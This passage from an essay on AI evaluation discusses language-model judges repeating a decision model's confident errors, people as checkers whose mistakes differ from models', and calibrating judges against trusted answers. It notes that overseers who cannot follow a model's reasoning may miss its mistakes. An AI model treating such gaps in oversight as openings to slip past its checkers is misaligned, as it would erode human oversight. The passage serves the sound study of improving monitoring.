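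Choosing a different kind of judge may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which return probabilities instead of text. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even with more reasoning effort. The researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was shared training, unstated conventions in the marking scheme or disagreement among the human raters.

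People may be useful checkers because they make different mistakes from models. If so, that is a reason to welcome a model's loss of a human bias, since the model and its overseer would share fewer blind spots. It is also a reason to keep people involved after models become more accurate than people. But the evidence for this comes from comparisons between models, and a person who can't follow a model's reasoning may not catch many of its mistakes.

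Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to measure each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. A statistician can supply those answers for the cab problem, but ordinary raters might get it wrong and give full marks to judges that made the same mistake. The trusted answer for the refused dollar would depend on whose values the developers had decided to trust.
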